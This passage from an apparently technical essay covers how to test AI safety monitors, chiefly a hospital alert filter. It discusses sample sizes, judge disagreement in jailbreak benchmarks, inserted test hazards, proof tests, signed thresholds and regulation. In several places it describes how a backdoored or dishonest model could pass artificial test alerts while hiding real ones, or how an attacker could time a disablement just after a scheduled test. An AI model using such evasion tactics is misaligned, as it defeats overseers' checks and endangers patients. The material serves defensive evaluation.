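The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A run of 300 cases without a miss therefore supports a claim that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of hazards, and 3,000 cases support a claim of fewer than 0.1%. The invented retest had 100 deteriorating patients, so even if the monitor had caught all of them, its true miss rate could still have been 3%.

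A team that expects a few misses can plan a larger test.

| Misses found | Cases needed for "below 1%" | Cases needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 |

The team has to choose the row before testing starts. A monitor that misses 1% of hazards has a 4.9% chance of passing a 300-case test. If the developer makes a useless change after each failure and tries again with 300 new cases, the chance of at least one pass reaches 50% after 14 attempts. The final test would look convincing on its own, so the team should also report the failed tests.

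Cases from the same patient aren't independent. Thirty hourly readings from each of ten patients make 300 cases, but if the results within a patient have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 19 independent cases. A test with no failures would then support an upper limit of about 15% on the failure rate. Known-positive cases are also scarce. If 5% of patients deteriorate, a hospital needs the records of 6,000 patients to find 300 such cases, and 60,000 to find 3,000.

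Comparing two versions also takes a lot of data. In the invented retest, the old monitor caught 19 patients that the new one missed, and the new one caught nine that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time. A hospital deciding whether to release the new version needs evidence that it is no worse, and these results are weak evidence that it is worse.

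### Narrow faults and attackers who choose their cases

Suppose a backdoor or a faulty sensor hides the alerts for 0.1% of hazards. The chance that 300 random known-positive cases include at least one of them is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.26

so the test would miss the fault about three times out of four. Finding it with 95% probability would take about 3,000 cases.

Targeted sampling needs far fewer cases than random sampling if the testers can guess where the fault might be. Suppose the fault hides half of the alerts from one type of probe, and that probe accounts for 0.2% of hazards. Testing five cases with that probe would reveal the fault 97% of the time. Testing five cases from each of 50 sensor types, sites and patient groups would take 250 cases, fewer than the random test.

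The pooled miss rate from such a sample doesn't estimate the rate on the ward, because rare groups are overrepresented. The team can correct this by weighting each group's rate by its share of real hazards, although five cases per group give only a rough figure. Targeted sampling also misses faults in groups that nobody thought to test. I would therefore use both kinds of sample and report their results separately.

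Testing on a random sample of ordinary patients, however large, can't show how well a monitor would withstand an adaptive attacker. The 3/n rule applies to the average miss rate over cases like those in the sample, but an attacker can pick the worst case. A monitor that misses one hazard in 200 would get through a 300-case test without a miss 22% of the time. An attacker who could try 1,000 random variations of a patient's readings, each with the same chance of a miss, would find at least one miss more than 99% of the time. A search guided by the model's scores would usually need fewer tries, and it could reach combinations of readings that no ordinary patient produces.

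If the team runs a particular attack on 300 independent cases and it never succeeds, the rule's 1% limit holds for that attack, with the same number of tries, on similar cases. The limit doesn't extend to attacks developed later, as Nasr and colleagues' attacks on published defences showed.

### Automated judges that disagree

These calculations assume that the team can tell a hit from a miss. That is easy when the system logs each alert that reaches the screen, but harder when a language model writes a summary for an analyst and someone has to decide whether it understated the attack. Red teams often leave such decisions to another program, called a judge.

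In *When Scanners Lie* (March 2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They ran Garak, an open-source program that attacks language models automatically, on three models and collected about 23,000 answers. Garak's own judges mostly look for set words or patterns. For 22 of Garak's 25 attack types, these judges disagreed with a judge built on the language model Grok-4.1 on more than 5% of the answers. For six types, they disagreed on more than half.

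The researchers then used a third model, GPT-5.2, to check both. It agreed with the Grok judge 89% of the time and with Garak's judges 72% of the time. If a is the share of answers on which the Grok judge and the checker agree, the study gives the measured attack success rate a margin of

r = 1 − a

on either side. It reports margins of up to 33 percentage points.

This is a worst case. If two judges disagree on 33 of 100 answers, their success rates differ by 33 points only when every disagreement goes the same way. If 17 go one way and 16 the other, the rates differ by one point. But the study's table gives only 59.5% agreement for attacks that raise controversial topics, which implies a margin of about 40 points. And the checker matched a human's labels on only 93% of 200 answers.

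The choice of judge can even change which system looks safer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same 1,040 answers from two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, under one method of attack. The HarmBench classifier found more successful attacks on Llama-2 (4.4%, against 1.9% on Llama-3). OpenAI's moderation tool found more on Llama-3 (7.7%, against 3.5% on Llama-2), largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A human labeller found little difference, with 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3.

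For a before-and-after comparison, the team should therefore save the answers from both versions and score them together, with the same judge, instructions and cutoff. Changing the cutoff alone can greatly change the measured success rate. Using one judge's scores, Wan and colleagues found a rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more out of 5 as successes, but 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5.

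Using one judge throughout still doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example of two systems that differ only in how well the judge scores their answers. On average, the judge reports an attack success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. If p is the true success rate, s is the share of successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate is

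m = sp + f(1 − p)

Suppose 30% of attacks succeed both before and after a fix, and the judge wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes throughout. The fix makes the model's summaries vaguer, so the judge now detects 60% of the successful attacks instead of 90%. The measured success rate falls from 30.5% to 21.5%, even though the true rate is still 30%.

To correct for this, the team can have people label a random sample of answers from each version, estimate s and f separately, and calculate

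p = (m − f) / (s − f)

People can then check the disputed answers as well. In the Llama test, the eight judges disagreed on only 112 of the 1,040 answers, and those 112 included 39 of the 48 attacks that the human labeller counted as successful.

All three studies concern harmful or disallowed answers from language models, so their figures don't measure error rates in alert triage. But the same problem would arise wherever a judge has to interpret text.

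### Known hazards inserted into live work

Once the system is in use, a hospital can keep adding known-positive cases to the ordinary ones. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of passengers' bags. When officers spot a threat, they press a button and immediately learn whether it was a test. If it was, they examine the bag again without the added image.

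In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests at one European airport. The system added a threat to 2.9% of bags. Officers who did better on the added pictures were also more likely to find real items in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle weapons or dummy bombs through the checkpoint. But officers found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the added pictures. A system that catches 90% of inserted hazards may therefore catch a smaller share of real ones.

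Part of the difference may come from tests that look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 such pictures. About a third showed a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system had added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had added the threat to a bag.

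Artificial test cases are a bigger problem if the supplier may be dishonest, because a model that could recognise them could raise every test alert and still hide real ones. The hospital should base its test cases on recorded patients, give them ordinary-looking names and numbers, and keep the list from the supplier. After the nurse responds to a test alert, the screen can show that it was a test. The hospital should never add false readings to a real patient's record, because someone might treat the patient based on those readings.

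One test case a day would find a broad fault quickly. If a threshold change hid 30% of valid alerts, there would be a 96% chance that at least one test alert would go missing within nine days. A fault that hid 0.1% of alerts would take about 1,000 days to find on average. The San Diego sepsis system produced about 235 alerts a month, so a daily test would add about 13% to the nurses' alert load. A hospital could reduce this by stopping most test alerts just before the screen and letting only a few reach the nurses.

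The test cases also have to stay difficult. At the airport, the average detection rate rose over four years, perhaps partly because officers had come to know the pictures. Their scores became so similar that it took 189 tests per officer, instead of 93, to tell stronger officers from weaker ones. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest pictures when the average approaches 90%. A hospital testing the monitor should include patients whose confidence scores are only just above the filter's threshold, because the filter will suppress their alerts first if scores fall.

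### Periodic tests for hidden failures

An alarm that fails silently may stay dead until someone tests it or needs it. Engineers in functional safety, the field that covers automatic protection in factories and plants, look for such faults with periodic proof tests. If failures occur at a constant rate λ and the last test was t hours ago, the chance that the alarm is now dead is approximately λt. The average over a test interval of T hours is

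(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

Suppose λ is 0.00001 an hour, or one failure in about 11 years. The chance that the alarm isn't working then averages 0.4% with monthly tests and 4.4% with yearly ones.

This assumes that each test finds every possible failure. If the monthly test finds only 90% of them and the others stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years, the average becomes

0.9 × 0.365% + 0.1 × 43.8% = 4.7%

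which is slightly worse than a complete test once a year. A hospital that tests its alarm by sending a message straight to the nurse's screen is running this kind of partial test, because it skips the sensor, the model and the filter.

The formula also assumes that failures happen at random, as when a part wears out. Software doesn't wear out, and updates introduce many of the faults that hide alerts, so a hospital should test after every change as well as every month.

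An attacker chooses when to act. Someone who disables the alarm just after a scheduled test has up to a month before the next one, and someone who restores it shortly before each test may never be caught. Unannounced tests prevent the second tactic. More frequent tests shorten the time an attacker has, but λT/2 can't be used to estimate the chance of an attack.

### Signed thresholds and samples of dropped alerts

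A test shows how the system behaved with the settings used at the time. To keep those settings in place, a hospital can put the threshold, the temperature, the model version and the rule for missing scores in one file and sign it digitally. The signature is calculated from the file with a secret key, and the filter checks it with the matching public key before using the file. The check fails if, for example, an administrator has raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 without approval.

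If the signature check fails, the filter should pass all alerts unfiltered and report the fault. A filter that stopped working instead could suppress every alert on the ward, which would give an attacker an easier way to block them.

Signing doesn't help if the same person can edit the file and use the key, so one person should propose a change and another should sign it. A signature also doesn't show that the approved threshold is sensible, so the change record should include the reason for the change and the alert recall before and after it. If each entry also contains a code calculated from the previous entry, and someone outside the system keeps a copy of the latest code, rewriting an old entry will leave a detectable mismatch. Logging the threshold with each dropped alert can reveal that an intruder changed the value in memory after the file passed its check.

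A correctly signed filter can still drop valid alerts, and reviewing a random sample of the alerts it drops gives a rough estimate of how many. Suppose the filter drops 1,000 alerts a month, and a clinician reviews 100 of them and finds three that were valid. The best estimate is that the filter dropped 30 valid alerts that month, with a 95% range of about six to 85. If the clinician had found none, the upper limit under the 3/n rule would still be about 30. A small monthly review can therefore reveal a serious problem but can't rule one out. Pooling several months of reviews narrows the range if the settings stay the same.

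The person who controls the filter shouldn't choose the sample. The hospital should also record the true outcomes, so that hidden hazards aren't labelled as false alarms in the data used for the next recalibration.

Reviewing dropped alerts would miss patients whom the model classifies as stable with high confidence, so the hospital needs a second sample drawn from these patients. Hazards are much rarer among them than among dropped alerts, so the hospital would do better to start from discharge records and look for patients who deteriorated without an alert.

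### What the official texts require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to protect scores. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lifecycle. They must also resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs or performance, which should cover attacks that lower the confidence of a correct alert. The attacks the article lists include poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained models and inputs designed to make a model err. Lowering the confidence of a correct alert doesn't fit the last of these well, because the model's answer is still right.

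Article 15 mentions neither uncertainty scores nor retesting after a fix. Suppliers must declare their systems' accuracy, but accuracy can't reveal alerts that a filter has dropped. Article 9 requires tests against measures and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but a changed alert threshold might not count as one, especially if the supplier had planned for it in the original assessment.

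None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to two later dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out which systems each one covers:

- From 2 December 2027, the requirements apply to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including critical infrastructure. A safety system in a water plant could fall here.
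- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in products regulated under other EU laws, including medical devices. The hospital monitor would probably fall here.

Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though separate rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to some products if their sector's law gives equal protection. Machinery moves almost entirely to its own sector's rules, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to those rules.

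The Omnibus defines a safety component partly by the purpose its supplier states. A supplier might say a confidence filter is for saving staff time, which the recitals don't treat as a safety function. But the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people, and that seems to include a filter that can hide a patient's deterioration.

Suppliers still lack most of the technical detail. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The rest are still in development. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, and that guidance could include checks like the ones described here.

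The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance isn't binding, though some cybersecurity duties for medical devices are law. Its cybersecurity guidance recommends penetration testing. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers make agreed changes without a new application, comes closest to recommending a retest. That guidance recommends that each plan state how the manufacturer will retrain the model and what results the new version must achieve. A January 2025 draft on AI in medical devices lists threats such as data poisoning and model evasion, but not manipulated confidence scores.

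The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and mainly supplies shared terms. The 2025 edition sorts attacks by aims such as disrupting a service, corrupting its results or exposing private data. It has no separate class for attacks on uncertainty scores, although an overconfidence attack would fit under corrupted results. It also describes adaptive attacks on published defences but doesn't specify how many trials to run or what result counts as a pass.
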